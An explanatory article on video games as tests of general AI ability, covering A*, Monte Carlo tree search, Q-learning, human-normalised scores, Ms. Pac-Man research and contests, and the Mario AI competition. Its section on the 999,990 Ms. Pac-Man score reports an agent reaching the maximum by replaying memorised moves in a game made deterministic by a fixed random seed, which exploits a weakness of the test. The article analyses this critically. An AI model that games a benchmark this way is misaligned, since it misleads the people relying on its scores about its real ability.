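# Video games as a test of general intelligence in AI, from Ms. Pac-Man and Super Mario to games made to be unfamiliar

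## Agents, games and what a score can show

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have used video games as tests since the 1990s. They connect a program to a game, let it play, and compare its score with those of other programs or people. The early tests used one game at a time, such as Ms. Pac-Man or Super Mario Bros. Later tests used dozens of games together, and some of the newest use games that the program's makers have never seen. The tests broadened because playing one game well is a narrow skill, and many researchers want evidence of general intelligence. They usually take that to mean the ability to reach goals in many different environments, and some have tried to turn this definition into a formula.

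Games were used to test machine intelligence before video games existed. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) traces the practice to Alan Turing, who considered chess an important subject for computer science, and to Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program contained arguably the first algorithm that learned from reward. The most famous test was the match in which IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Video games share the practical advantages of board games and add others. Scoring is automatic, so nobody has to judge the play. Copies cost little or nothing, and a program's mistakes don't damage equipment, as a robot's can. Games can also run much faster than a human player could follow. Schaul and colleagues mention a version of Super Mario Bros. that gets through a couple of hundred games per second. Because designers make games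 for people, who learn as they play, even a weak player can usually score a little, and scores rise considerably with skill.

### One tick of a maze game

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes a game and chooses an action. In a small maze game like Pac-Man, for example, the player steers a character through corridors, earns 10 points for each pill and loses a life on touching a ghost. The game advances in short steps called ticks. At the start of one tick, the agent receives an observation showing its character at a junction, with a pill one square to the left and a ghost three squares to the right. The agent chooses "left". The game then moves the character, moves the ghost according to the game's rules, removes the pill and adds 10 points, which are the agent's reward for that tick. The agent then receives a new observation, and the loop repeats until the character has cleared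 the maze or has no lives left.

Small changes to this loop make a test much easier or harder. The observation may be a list of objects and their positions, or it may be raw pixels, in which case the agent first has to find the ghost. The game may wait for the agent's choice or continue without it. GVG-AI, the framework used by Soemers, Sironi and colleagues (2024) in *Enhancements for Real-Time Monte-Carlo Tree Search in General Video Game Playing*, runs many small two-dimensional games and allows an agent 40 milliseconds per tick. Rewards may also be immediate or delayed. Eating a pill earns points at once, but a turn into a dead end may not lead to the loss of a life until ten ticks later, and the agent then has to work out which earlier choice was the mistake.

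### Agents that plan

A planning agent searches ahead before each move, usually without any training. To do this it needs a forward model, a simulator of the game in which it can test actions before playing them. Soemers and colleagues describe two main functions of the forward model in GVG-AI. "Copy" duplicates the current state, and "advance" applies an action to produce a possible next state. The agent needs copies because "advance" overwrites the state and can't be undone. At the junction, the agent can copy the state, advance "left" and find 10 more points, then take a fresh copy, advance "right" a few times and find that the ghost has caught it. If the ghost moves partly at random, the agent sees only one of several possible futures in each trial, so it may have to try the same action repeatedly.

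A forward model lets an agent simulate the results of its actions before choosing one. Perez-Liebana, Samothrakis and colleagues (2016) explain in *General Video Game AI* that their framework never gives agents the rules or the conditions for winning, so agents must discover them through simulation and play. The forward model still helps a great deal, because a person at an arcade machine cannot try out many possible moves and undo them before acting.

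When the goal is a known place, a planning agent can use A* (pronounced "A star"), a search method that Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (1968). A* keeps a list of positions that it has reached but not yet explored further. It always continues from the position n with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

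where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the cost still to go. The authors' example is a road map, with the airline distance to the destination as the estimate. In a maze, the number of squares to the exit, ignoring walls, does the same job. Suppose one open square lies 4 steps from the start and an estimated 6 from the exit, for a total of 10, while another lies 7 steps from the start and an estimated 2 from the exit, for a total of 9. A* continues from the second square, although it took longer to reach.

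Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that A* finds a shortest path as long as its estimate of the remaining distance is never too high. On a road map, the straight-line distance meets this condition because no road can be shorter. An estimate of zero everywhere also meets it, but it gives the search no guidance, so A* generally has to examine many more positions. A* therefore needs someone who knows the goal and can supply a decent estimate of the distance to it. This is easy when the goal is to reach an exit, but hard in a game whose aim nobody has explained.

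Monte Carlo tree search gets by with less. It builds a tree of possible futures from many simulated games, and each simulation has four steps:

1. Selection: starting from the present state, follow actions already in the tree until reaching a point where some action is still untried.
2. Play-out: continue from there with random or partly random moves, up to the end of the game or a depth limit.
3. Expansion: add one or more of the new states to the tree.
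4. Backpropagation: carry the result back along the path, updating the average result and the visit count of every state on it.

When time runs out, the agent plays the action with the best average. The selection step needs a rule for dividing time between actions that look good and actions that it has barely tried. The usual rule picks the action with the highest value of

mean value + C·√(ln N / n)

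where the mean value is the action's average result so far, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, N is the number of visits to the current state, n is the number of times the search has tried this action there, and C sets the appetite for exploration. Say the search has visited the junction 100 times, going left 80 times with an average of 0.6 and right 20 times with an average of 0.4. With C = 1, left comes to about 0.84 and right to about 0.88, so the next simulation goes right, because the search knows less about it. With C = 0.5 the totals are about 0.72 and 0.64, and it goes left.

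The rule comes from the study of slot machines with unknown payouts, where a gambler faces the same dilemma. In *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006), Kocsis and Szepesvári applied the rule to trees and proved that the chance of settling on a wrong action falls towards zero as the number of simulations grows.

Forty milliseconds is far from that limit. Soemers and colleagues found that in some GVG-AI games the search could not complete even one simulation per available action, and it then played almost at random. Random play-outs can also produce misleading estimates. In Frogs, a game about crossing a road and a river, random moves put the frog under a truck so often that the search rates every route across as bad. The frog therefore stays where it is until the game times out, which counts as a loss. A combination of remedies for such problems raised the win rate over sixty games from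 31.0% to 48.4%. The basic search method did not change, so a good part of the result on a real-time test depends on engineering under a time limit.

### Agents that learn

A learning agent improves by adjusting itself to experience of the game. It can do without a forward model, but it may need an enormous number of practice games. Most learning agents use reinforcement learning, a family of methods that change an agent's behaviour so as to increase its total reward. Q-learning is a standard example. The agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as it can afterwards. After every tick it corrects that estimate:

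Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and "max" is the highest estimate among the actions a′ available there. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count less than immediate ones. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction.

Suppose the agent's estimate for going left at the junction is 20. It goes left, gains 10 points for the pill, and arrives at a square where its best estimate is 40. With γ = 0.9, this result implies a value of 10 + 0.9 × 40 = 46 for going left, which is 26 above the old estimate. With α = 0.1, the agent raises its estimate by a tenth of that difference, to 22.6. Over many games, these small corrections also account for delayed rewards. Losing a life lowers the estimate for the last move before the ghost, later visits lower the estimate for the move before that, and eventually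 the estimate for the turn into the dead end falls too. The agent must sometimes try actions with low estimates, or it would never find out which of those estimates are wrong.

A table of estimates works for a tiny maze because the maze has few states. A screen full of pixels has too many, so researchers replace the table with a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. This approach is called deep reinforcement learning.

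Neuroevolution trains neural networks by imitating natural selection. In the basic procedure described in *Neuroevolution in Games* (Risi and Togelius, 2014), a population of networks plays the game, and each network receives a fitness value, such as its final score. The fitter networks are more likely to reproduce. Their offspring carry small random changes (mutation) or mix the features of two parents (crossover), and they replace the less fit networks. The cycle typically repeats for hundreds or thousands of generations. Unlike Q-learning, neuroevolution needs only one number at the end of each trial, so it suits almost any game, but it ignores which tick earned which points. Risi and Togelius also warn that a person cannot easily tell what the finished network does by looking at it.

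In practice, the two families overlap. A planning agent can use a trained network to evaluate the positions its search reaches. AlphaGo, which beat leading human players at Go, combined learned networks with tree search.

### From points to percentages

Raw points mean little outside their own game. A score of 3,200 might be hopeless in one and superb in another. Researchers who test an agent on several games therefore rescale each result to a human-normalised score:

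100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

A human-normalized score sets random play at 0% and the human reference player at 100%. If random play earns 200 points, the human 6,200 and the agent 3,200, the agent's score is 100 × (3,200 − 200) / (6,200 − 200) = 50%. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the measure to 2015 work on Atari 2600 games by Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues.

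The result depends heavily on which humans set the reference score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses scores from professional game testers and calls the measure an expert score, whereas *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) describes its 100% mark as average human performance. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) measures agents against human records, a much higher standard. If the record in the worked example were 60,200 points, the same agent's score would drop from 50% to 5%, in the band the 2019 paper labels "poor".

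Averaging scores across games can also hide poor play on most of them. If an agent scores 1,000% on one game and 20% on each of three others, its mean is 265%, far above the human level of 100%, even though it plays three of the four games at a fifth of that level. Its median is 20%. In *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced a collection of Atari games as a test for agents, one learning method had a much better average than its rivals entirely because of its score on a single game, Zaxxon. *The Reactor* (2017) points out that a mean gives extra weight to games at which computers are good and people are bad.

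The median can also mislead because, as *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) points out, it can stay the same when an agent scores zero on nearly half the tasks. An agent with scores of 0%, 0%, 110%, 120% and 130% has a median of 110%, even though it cannot play two of its five games. Many recent papers prefer the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. For the four-game example it gives 20%. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* adopts it because easy games such as Breakout and Boxing would otherwise inflate the total. This is sensible for comparing two learning methods but less helpful for judging general ability, since the discarded results include the worst failures. The full list of scores for each game is more useful for that purpose than any average.

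### Three claims behind one score

If an agent reaches 150% on the maze game, the score is direct evidence for the modest claim that its method works on that game. Ruling out luck still takes repeated runs, and a typical run is more informative than the best of many. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, add that a score reflects the whole configured system, including what the agent could observe and whether the game paused while it chose an action.

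A score on one game is almost no evidence for the much bolder claim that the agent is general and would also do well at other games. The agent might depend on a rule such as "turn back when a ghost is within four squares", which is useless in a game without ghosts. Contests on a single game reward this kind of tailoring. Perez-Liebana and colleagues observe that a world-champion agent for the strategy game StarCraft cannot play Pac-Man.

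Testing on more games helps, but it matters what stays the same from one game to the next. A learning algorithm may master fifty games by starting afresh on each. That is a good result for the algorithm, but each of the fifty agents it produces may be able to play only one game. Luo and colleagues treat strong play within one game and transfer to another as separate achievements, and they also distinguish between kinds of novelty. A new level tests whether the agent can handle a new layout under the old rules. A new game may change the rules, the controls and the aim, or it may share most of them with a game the agent already knows. François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), proposed a stricter test, which measures how efficiently an AI trained on one game learns related games that have been kept secret from its developers. The games are kept secret because developers who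 know the test can build their own understanding of it into the program.

The third claim is that practice at games builds ability that is useful elsewhere. No game score can establish that by itself, however many games it covers. The evidence has to come from outside games, ideally from comparing systems that differ only in whether they trained on games. Rohlfshagen, Liu and colleagues say in *Pac-Man Conquers Academia* that techniques developed for game playing often transfer easily to other domains. That may be so, but people are the ones who apply those techniques to new problems. An algorithm can be useful in logistics even if the agent that played Pac-Man with it can do nothing else. Schaul and colleagues answer "well, no" to the old hope that progress in chess would produce methods for real-world problems.

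*AI GameStore* (2026) argues that people invent and pass on games to prepare themselves for the world, so all the games people could devise would together cover the skills that human life requires. This is a fair reason to expect games to exercise human abilities, but a program may reach a high score without using those abilities. After Deep Blue's victory, most commentators concluded that chess could not require intelligence, since search and a massive database had been enough. Schaul and colleagues see this as an example of people changing the standard for intelligence whenever a machine succeeds. Their criticism is fair, but Deep Blue's ability was still narrow, since it could not have played checkers.

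## Ms. Pac-Man as a test, 1992 to 2018

Rohlfshagen and colleagues estimate that Pac-Man and its sequel Ms. Pac-Man have probably featured in more research than any other video game. The rules are short, nearly everyone knows them, and a program can treat the maze as a graph of junctions and corridors. Between 1992 and 2018, researchers tried almost every kind of agent on the game. Scores rose considerably, but most of the agents relied heavily on their designers' knowledge of this one game, and the highest score came from replaying recorded moves.

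### Pills, ghosts and chance

In the original Pac-Man of 1980, the player clears a maze of 240 pills worth 10 points each and four power pills worth 50. Four ghosts leave a pen in the centre one by one and hunt the player, who has three lives. A power pill briefly turns the ghosts blue and slows them to half speed, and the player can then eat them for 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 points in succession. A single power pill can therefore yield 3,050 points, more than the 2,400 from all the ordinary pills. Bonus fruits add a little to the score, and clearing the maze starts the next level.

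Most of the points come from the ghosts, which are also the only danger. Experienced players let all four ghosts come close before eating a power pill, so they can catch the whole group while it is blue. Schrum and Miikkulainen, in *Evolving Multimodal Behavior With Modular Neural Networks in Ms. Pac-Man*, say the game is difficult because it requires several modes of behaviour. The agent has to flee from a ghost one moment and chase it the next, while still eating all the pills.

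A weakness of Pac-Man as a test is that its ghosts follow fixed rules with no randomness, so the same moves always lead to the same game. Players worked out safe routes, published them in strategy guides and memorised them. An agent could do the same without looking at the screen. Ms. Pac-Man, released in 1982, made the ghosts' movements partly random and added four new mazes. Steve Golson, one of its creators, told Microsoft that the designers deliberately made it less predictable than Pac-Man. A memorised route fails as soon as a ghost takes a different turning, so the player has to watch and respond. People can still play it extremely well. The arcade record rose to 921,360 points in a game of more than 130 stages, according to GameSpot's *Ms. Pac-Man world record broken*.

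### Evolved programs and learned rules

In 1992, John Koza became the first to apply evolutionary methods to Ms. Pac-Man. He used genetic programming, which resembles neuroevolution but evolves whole programs instead of the weights of a network. The programs were built from 13 basic operations, which produced moves such as "go towards the nearest pill", and two conditionals that chose between branches. Koza wrote a version of the game with a single maze, in which the ghosts chased the player 80% of the time and otherwise moved at random. The basic operations already included finding the way to a pill, so the programs mainly had to evolve an order of priority among aims. Koza gave only one score, which Szita and Lőrincz (2007), in *Learning to Play Using Low-Complexity Rule-Based Policies*, converted to about 5,000 points under their own scoring. By Koza's count, the evolved program missed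 another 9,000 points because it didn't eat all four ghosts each time they turned blue.

In 2005 Simon Lucas evolved a neural network to play a fuller version of the game. The network scored each location Ms. Pac-Man could move to, based on handcrafted inputs that included the distances from there to the ghosts and the nearest pills. The agent then moved to the location with the best score. It averaged 4,781 points over 100 games and often cleared the first level. Lucas judged that it played like a reasonable human novice.

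Lucas also ran the experiment on a version of the game without randomness. High-scoring players were much easier to evolve there, but they played well only in that version.

Szita and Lőrincz used rules that a person can read. They defined ten simple observations, such as the distance to the nearest ghost, and a set of actions, such as "move away from the nearest ghost". A typical rule was "if the nearest ghost is less than 4 squares away, start fleeing". They combined these into 42 rules that looked useful, then used a learning method to select which rules to include and set their order of priority.

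The learning method, called the cross-entropy method, refines random guesses over many rounds. The agent's rule list had 30 slots, and each slot had a probability for every rule that might fill it. In each round the computer drew 1,000 lists at random from these probabilities, played three games with each, and picked the 50 lists with the best average scores. It then moved each rule's probability for a slot 60% of the way towards the share of those 50 lists that had the rule in that slot. If a rule had a 5% probability of filling a slot but filled it in 40% of the best lists, its new probability was 0.05 + 0.6 × (0.40 − 0.05) = 0.26. After 50 rounds almost every probability was close to 0 or 1, which left one definite list.

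The learned lists averaged 8,186 points on the first level, where the maximum is 13,900 plus fruit. Five people who had played such games before but were not experts averaged 8,064. Szita and Lőrincz also wrote a complete rule list by hand, with some trial and error, and it averaged 7,547, so learning improved on their own list by about 8%. When the computer assembled its rules at random from the same observations and actions, learning reached only 6,382. A random selection of the hand-written rules, in random order, scored 676. Learning clearly helped, since it had to find a good combination among very many bad ones, but people had already solved much of the problem by deciding what the agent could notice and do.

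The human players lured the ghosts together before eating a power pill, but none of the agents using learned lists did. The agents also had no way to tell how long the ghosts would stay blue. Schrum and Miikkulainen later evolved networks made of several modules, and luring emerged in some of them.

### The screen-capture contest

Most early researchers wrote their own version of Ms. Pac-Man, often a simplified one, so nobody could tell whose agent was better. The University of Essex responded with a contest on the original game, which ran from 2007 to 2011. The programs copied the pixels from the screen, worked out where the ghosts and pills were, and chose a direction while the game kept running. They had no access to the game's internal data.

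Reading the screen was a large part of the task. One 2010 entry tracked the ghosts' eyes, which point in the new direction just before a ghost turns, and stored the positions of ghosts that had disappeared into a tunnel. The organisers usually ran each program ten times before the conference and three times in front of the audience, and the highest single score won.

| Event | Working entries | Winner | Best score |
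|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 3 | default program | 3,810 |
| 2008 | 11 | Fitzgerald and colleagues | 15,970 |
| 2009, first event | 4 | Thawonmas and colleagues | 13,059 |
| 2009, second event | 3 | Thawonmas and colleagues | 30,010 |
| 2010 | 7 | Martin and colleagues | 21,250 |
| 2011 | 5 | Ikehata and Ito | 36,280 |

The 2008 winner, RAMP, was a set of hand-written rules. At each junction it checked conditions such as how many ghosts were "close" or "very close", and then grazed, ate, evaded or ran. The 2009 winner applied seven rules in order of priority and used A* to measure distances.

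Robles and Lucas brought tree search to Ms. Pac-Man at about the same time. At each step, their program listed every path of up to 40 moves. It discarded paths with a ghost on them and chose among the rest based on the pills along them and where they ended. If no path was safe, it took the one on which the ghost was furthest away. The program ignored which way the ghosts were heading and whether they were edible, so its predictions were crude.

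Ikehata and Ito won in 2011 with Monte Carlo tree search. The original game has no forward model, so they wrote a simplified simulation with approximate rules for the ghosts and ran the search in it. They also programmed it to recognise pincer movements, in which ghosts close in from both ends of a corridor. An early version survived well but left mazes unfinished. They then made the program eat the pills in dangerous places first, which almost doubled its best score.

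Foderaro and colleagues went further by modelling the ghosts' different personalities, and their program predicted the ghosts' paths with 94.6% accuracy. After the contest ended, a refined version averaged 38,172 points. Its best game reached 65,200, which would have been its score in a contest decided by the best game.

### Programs on both sides

A second contest, Ms Pac-Man versus Ghosts, began in 2011 and removed the need to read the screen. The organisers wrote a new version of the game in Java and connected the programs to it directly. Entrants could write a program for Ms. Pac-Man, the four ghosts, or both, and every Ms. Pac-Man played against every ghost team. Each side had 40 milliseconds per move. A game lasted at most 16 levels. If a level was unfinished after 3,000 steps, it ended and Ms. Pac-Man received half the value of the remaining pills. This rule prevented ghost teams from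 stalling a game indefinitely by circling the last few pills.

The first event drew 13 competitors from nine countries, and one of the two events in 2012 drew 84 from 25 countries. The highest score in a single game at the first event, according to Engadget's *AI competition pits Ms. Pac-Man against ghosts in the Manichean struggle* (2011), was 69,240 points, by an entrant called Atif against ghosts entered by DarkRodry. At the other extreme, the ghost team Legacy2TheReckoning held a randomly moving Ms. Pac-Man to 410 points.

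Direct access to the game suited tree search, because a program could now simulate the real rules. It still had to predict what the opposing ghosts would do. Samothrakis and colleagues, who built one of the first Monte Carlo programs for the game, got their highest scores when they gave the search the ghosts' actual strategy. A program by Pepels and colleagues won one of the 2012 events and came second in the other. Its simulations switched between eating pills, eating ghosts and staying alive, depending on the situation. It also kept its search tree from one move to the next, so it didn't have to start again every 40 milliseconds. It gradually discounted old results and discarded the tree when something drastic happened, such as the loss of a life.

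Gizmodo compared the 69,240 points with the human record of over 900,000 and concluded that the programs were not doing well. They probably did play worse than the best people, but the two scores come from different versions of the game. The contest version had no fruit, the characters moved at constant speeds, and rivals supplied the ghosts and were trying to keep the score down. Under the rules that Rohlfshagen and colleagues give, 16 perfect levels with 240 pills each would yield roughly 16 × (2,400 + 4 × 3,050) = 233,600 points at the arcade game's values, so no human or program could have come near the arcade record in that contest.

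The same problem affects most comparisons between Ms. Pac-Man agents. Koza's version gave 2,000 points for a fruit, while Szita and Lőrincz's gave 100. Some versions stop after one level, and some give the player a single life. The tree search by Robles and Lucas scored about three times as much in their own version as in the original game, where it had to read the screen. Computer speed also matters, because a faster machine searches further in the same time. Rohlfshagen and colleagues leave out scores when they review individual agents because they consider such numbers misleading. Results from one contest event are much safer to compare, because everyone has the same rules and hardware.

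In 2016 the organisers made the game harder by letting Ms. Pac-Man and the ghosts see along a corridor only up to a certain distance or the next wall. The ghosts could send each other messages, for example about where they had seen Ms. Pac-Man, and the four shared one time allowance of 40 milliseconds. A planning agent in this version does not know the full state it is searching from, so it has to keep track of where unseen ghosts might be. Only two teams entered Ms. Pac-Man programs. The better one, GiangCao, averaged 6,349 points, against 2,448 for the organisers' simple rule-based example and 1,630 for random play. Rohlfshagen and colleagues suggest that the difficulty put people off, and note that the software came out only two months before the deadline. With so few entries, the result is weak evidence of how well programs can cope with limited sight.

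### One estimate for every object

In 2017 a team at Maluuba, a Canadian company that Microsoft had recently bought, announced that it had reached the maximum possible score on the Atari 2600 version of Ms. Pac-Man. The best published result for a learning agent under the usual test had been 6,673 points, compared with 15,693 for a human tester. The team's paper, *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017), attributes learning agents' difficulty with the game to the number of possible situations. A standard agent tries to estimate the total future reward for every situation as a whole, and there are around 10⁷⁷ possible combinations of pills, ghosts and positions.

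The Hybrid Reward Architecture breaks that estimate into many small ones. In its general form, each source of reward has its own value estimate, and the agent adds them up:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

For Ms. Pac-Man the procedure has five steps.

1. Software written for this game finds Ms. Pac-Man, the ghosts, the fruit and the pills on the screen.
2. As the agent explores, it creates a separate estimate for each location it visits. The estimate is a number between 0 and 1 for each direction, and it is higher if moving that way tends to bring Ms. Pac-Man to the location sooner.
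3. Every pill, fruit and ghost takes the estimate that belongs to its current location. A moving ghost therefore uses a different one each time it moves.
4. The agent multiplies each estimate by the object's weight. In the basic version this was 10 for a pill, 50 for a power pill, 200 for a fruit, 1,000 for a blue ghost and −1,000 for a dangerous ghost.
5. The agent adds up the results for each direction and takes the direction with the highest total.

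Suppose a pill lies to the left, with estimates of 0.8 for going left and 0.6 for going right, and a dangerous ghost lies to the right, with estimates of 0.01 for left and 0.03 for right. Left comes to 8 − 10 = −2 and right to 6 − 30 = −24, so the agent goes left. If the pill were on the ghost's side, the totals would be −4 for left and −22 for right, and the agent would still go left, away from the pill. The team ran into this problem when few pills remained. The ghosts' negative values outweighed the pills' positive ones, and the agent could not finish the level. To fix this, the team rescaled the combined value of everything worth points to between 0 and 1 and changed the ghosts' weight to −10.

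If each estimate were based on the best possible play for its own object, one pill's estimate could depend on the agent going left and another's on it going right, and the sum would include rewards that no single route can collect. Van Seijen and colleagues therefore estimated what would happen if Ms. Pac-Man moved at random after the next step. All the estimates are then based on the same behaviour, and in the general method they add up exactly to the value of random play. Choosing the best direction from these estimates is not guaranteed to be optimal, but the team found that it works well in many navigation tasks.

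Each location's estimate covers only about a thousand situations, one for each position and heading of Ms. Pac-Man in the maze, so the agent can store it in a simple table. The agent learned close to 1,800 of these estimates. After 5,000 games it scored 25,304 points from the normal start. It scored 23,770 when the team started it from random points in games played by people, which better tests whether it can respond to new situations. These scores are about 162% and 155% on the human-normalised scale. The first is about 9% of the highest human score on this version, 266,330 points.

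### The 999,990 points

The announced score was 999,990, about forty times as high. The team achieved it by adding another component, which they called executive memory. Whenever the agent completed a level without losing a life, this component recorded the whole sequence of moves. When the agent met the same level again, the component gave the recorded moves such high values that they overrode everything else. The agent then took fewer than 3,000 games to reach 999,990, which is the highest possible score because the counter returns to zero at a million.

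Ms. Pac-Man's ghosts are meant to move unpredictably, so replaying the same moves should not work. It worked here because the software that runs the Atari games draws its "random" numbers from a generator that always starts in the same state. The same moves therefore produce the same ghost movements. Researchers normally guard against this by making the agent wait a random number of ticks before it takes control, but Ms. Pac-Man opens with a pause longer than the maximum wait, so every game still begins identically. The test had lost the unpredictability that led researchers to prefer Ms. Pac-Man to Pac-Man, and a memorised route was enough again.

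Van Seijen and colleagues openly describe the experiment as exploiting a weakness of the test and note that the component does not generalise. Microsoft's announcement credited the record to dividing the problem among more than 150 agents and did not mention the recorded moves. Fortune (2017) repeated that account and misprinted the score as 990,900. The agent did score 999,990 points, but that result reflects a good memory in a game that repeats itself. The 23,770 points it scored from random starts are a better measure of its ability to play.

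### How much the designers supplied

In the published reviews of *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) from NIPS, a machine-learning conference, one referee regretted that a person had to specify the separate tasks, which takes a lot of engineering for each game and is "not really in the spirit of making general control algorithms". The same referee suspected that almost all of the performance came from the memory component. Another thought that any agent given that component would eventually beat the game.

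The agent achieved the two lower scores without memory, so the suspicion about memory is wrong for those scores. The point about human help is harder to dismiss, because people told the agent which things on the screen were objects, set the weights, and decided that an object's value should depend on its location.

Van Seijen and colleagues consider the ability to use such knowledge a strength of their method, and they offer two experiments to show that knowledge alone does not explain the result. In the first, they gave A3C, a standard deep learning agent, nearly the same object positions in place of raw pixels. Its score from the normal start rose only from 2,168 to 2,423, although it trained on about five times as many frames as their own agent. In the second, an agent had to collect five fruits on a grid. They trained the same network once with a single reward and once with a separate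 reward for each possible fruit location, and the split version learned clearly better. When they removed the inputs irrelevant to each fruit, the split version improved further, while the single-reward version got worse with the same network.

The fruit task is fairly good evidence that splitting the reward helps by itself, since both versions used the same network. The comparison is imperfect because the team tuned the learning settings for each version separately and reported each with the training target that suited it best, which was the value of random play for the split version and the value of the best possible play for the standard agent. The A3C experiment is weaker evidence because, although it rules out the idea that finding the objects was the main difficulty, A3C received neither the hand-set weights nor the ready-made link between locations and values. No experiment in the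 paper separates the effect of those choices in Ms. Pac-Man from the effect of the split, so either could account for most of the gap between 2,423 and 25,304.

More broadly, the authors answer that many real tasks also have rewards that people can divide up, and that even two or three parts can make a problem much smaller. That is plausible, and it makes the method useful to an engineer who understands the task. The computer scientist Doina Precup told Microsoft that dividing work in this way could be a step towards more general intelligence. The agent itself was far from that. It learned a separate set of estimates for each of the game's four mazes, so learning to get around the first maze didn't help it in the second.

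## The Mario AI competitions, 2009 to 2013

While the Ms. Pac-Man contests were running, Julian Togelius and Sergey Karakovskiy started a similar series with a version of Super Mario Bros. In the first contest, in 2009, a planning agent with its own copy of the game's physics cleared every level. The organisers then added levels in which Mario sometimes has to turn back, and no program in the next contest cleared them all. They also added separate contests, called tracks, for learning, human-like play and level design. Togelius, Shaker and colleagues, in *The Mario AI Championship 2009–2012*, list these official results:

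| Track | Year | Entries | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gameplay | 2009 | 15 | Robin Baumgarten |
| Gameplay | 2010 | 9 | REALM, by Bojarski and Congdon |
| Learning | 2010 | 4 | a version of REALM |
| Level generation | 2010 | 6 | Ben Weber |
| Level generation | 2012 | 11 | Chen, Cheng and Chiang |
| Turing Test (human-like play) | 2012 | 3 | VLS, by Satish, Ethiraj and Johansson |

### The game and its levels

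In Super Mario Bros., which Nintendo released in 1985, the player takes Mario from the left end of a two-dimensional level to the right end. Mario has to jump over gaps and avoid or kill enemies, and can collect coins and power-ups. The organisers built their test on Infinite Mario Bros, an open-source clone by Markus Persson, who later created Minecraft. The clone generates its own levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising the moves for one level. But the physics, enemies and aim stay the same, so the contest tested whether an agent could handle new levels of a game that the agent's designer knew thoroughly.

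The generator has a difficulty setting. At 0, the levels have no gaps, and the only enemies are goombas, which are slow and which Mario can kill by landing on them. Setting 1 adds gaps and turtle-like enemies called koopas. Setting 2 adds more enemies, some of which fly, and more and wider gaps.

Togelius and Karakovskiy reworked the program so that it could run several thousand times faster than the original game, and they removed all randomness from play. Every 40 milliseconds the agent receives a grid of 22 by 22 squares centred on Mario, which shows the nearby blocks and enemies. It also receives some facts about Mario, such as whether he is on the ground. Mario can be small, big or able to throw fireballs. When an enemy touches him, he drops back one stage, or the level ends if he is already small.

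The agent can press any combination of five buttons: left, right, duck, jump, and one that makes Mario run or shoot. That gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations, but many are redundant, since left and right together cancel out. *Comparing an A-Star and a Monte Carlo Tree Search based Agent* (Schäfer, 2025) reduces them to 12.

In the gameplay track, each agent played 40 generated levels and was scored on how far it got through each. The tie-breakers were the time left, the number of enemies killed and Mario's stage at the end. Togelius wrote in the 2009 call for entries that the organisers expected learning and optimisation methods to be useful in creating a winner, but they accepted any kind of program, including one written entirely by hand.

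### Baumgarten's search

Robin Baumgarten of Imperial College London entered a planning agent based on A*, the search method that always continues from the position with the lowest estimated total cost. He built it in about a week and spent two or three more optimising it. In August 2009 he posted a video of it for the other competitors in *My entry (Video)*, under the name RobinB (2009).

A planning agent needs a forward model, and the contest software didn't supply one, so Baumgarten made his own. Because the game was open source, he could reproduce its rules for friction, acceleration and enemy movement. The software gave the agent positions but no speeds, so the agent calculated speeds from successive positions. The grid was also too coarse for close dodging. At first Baumgarten got the enemies' exact positions by hacking the interface, as he admitted in RobinB's thread, and the organisers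 later made those positions available to everyone.

The search treats the game as a branching set of possible futures. Each point in the set, called a node, holds an action and a full copy of the game world, according to *mario-astar-robinbaumgarten*, Baumgarten's notes to his source code. The first node is the current frame. One branch from it represents running right for a frame, another running right while jumping, and so on for every useful combination of buttons. Each new node branches in the same way.

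To decide which node to continue from, the agent estimates how soon Mario could reach the right edge of the screen if nothing were in the way. Distance alone would be a poor guide, because Mario takes time to build up speed. Schäfer reconstructed the estimate from a later copy of the agent and the game's behaviour, then checked it against Baumgarten's original code and found them very similar. It predicts where Mario would be after T frames of sprinting right:

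x + 10.91·T − (88.26 − 9.09·v)

Here x is Mario's current position in pixels and v is his speed, which can reach 9.71. At full speed he covers 10.91 pixels per frame. The part in brackets is the distance he loses while accelerating, which is about 88 pixels from a standstill and zero at top speed. The further right the predicted position is, the sooner Mario will reach the edge.

Suppose one node has Mario standing still at position 500, and another has him at full speed at position 480. The first loses 88 pixels to acceleration, so it counts as 412, while the second still counts as 480. The agent therefore prefers the second node, where Mario is 20 pixels further back but will soon be about 68 pixels ahead.

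The agent then adds penalties. In Schäfer's reconstruction, a node in which Mario dies gets five times the penalty of one in which an enemy hurts him. Both penalties are smaller if the harm comes later, so when every path looks bad, the agent picks one on which Mario lasts longer. A smaller penalty applies to nodes that nearly repeat an earlier one, which means that Mario's positions are less than two pixels apart and the two moments in the game are within five frames of each other. Without this penalty, the search would waste time on paths that barely differ, such as one where Mario waits briefly and another where he steps right and then left.

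Simulating a frame takes far more computing time than anything else in the search, so the agent delays it. It first estimates a new node's value with simple formulas for Mario's next speed and position, and runs the simulation only when that node reaches the top of the list. If the estimate was too optimistic, perhaps because Mario ran into a wall, the node goes back on the list with its true value.

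Baumgarten's agent has 40 milliseconds to do all this. When the time is up, it takes the path to the best node it has found, or to the node furthest right if that one is much further right. It keeps its search tree for two frames so that it can search deeper, then starts again from Mario's new situation. A* is guaranteed to find a shortest path only if the search runs to the end, and the agent often has to act before then. It relies on frequent replanning to correct its mistakes.

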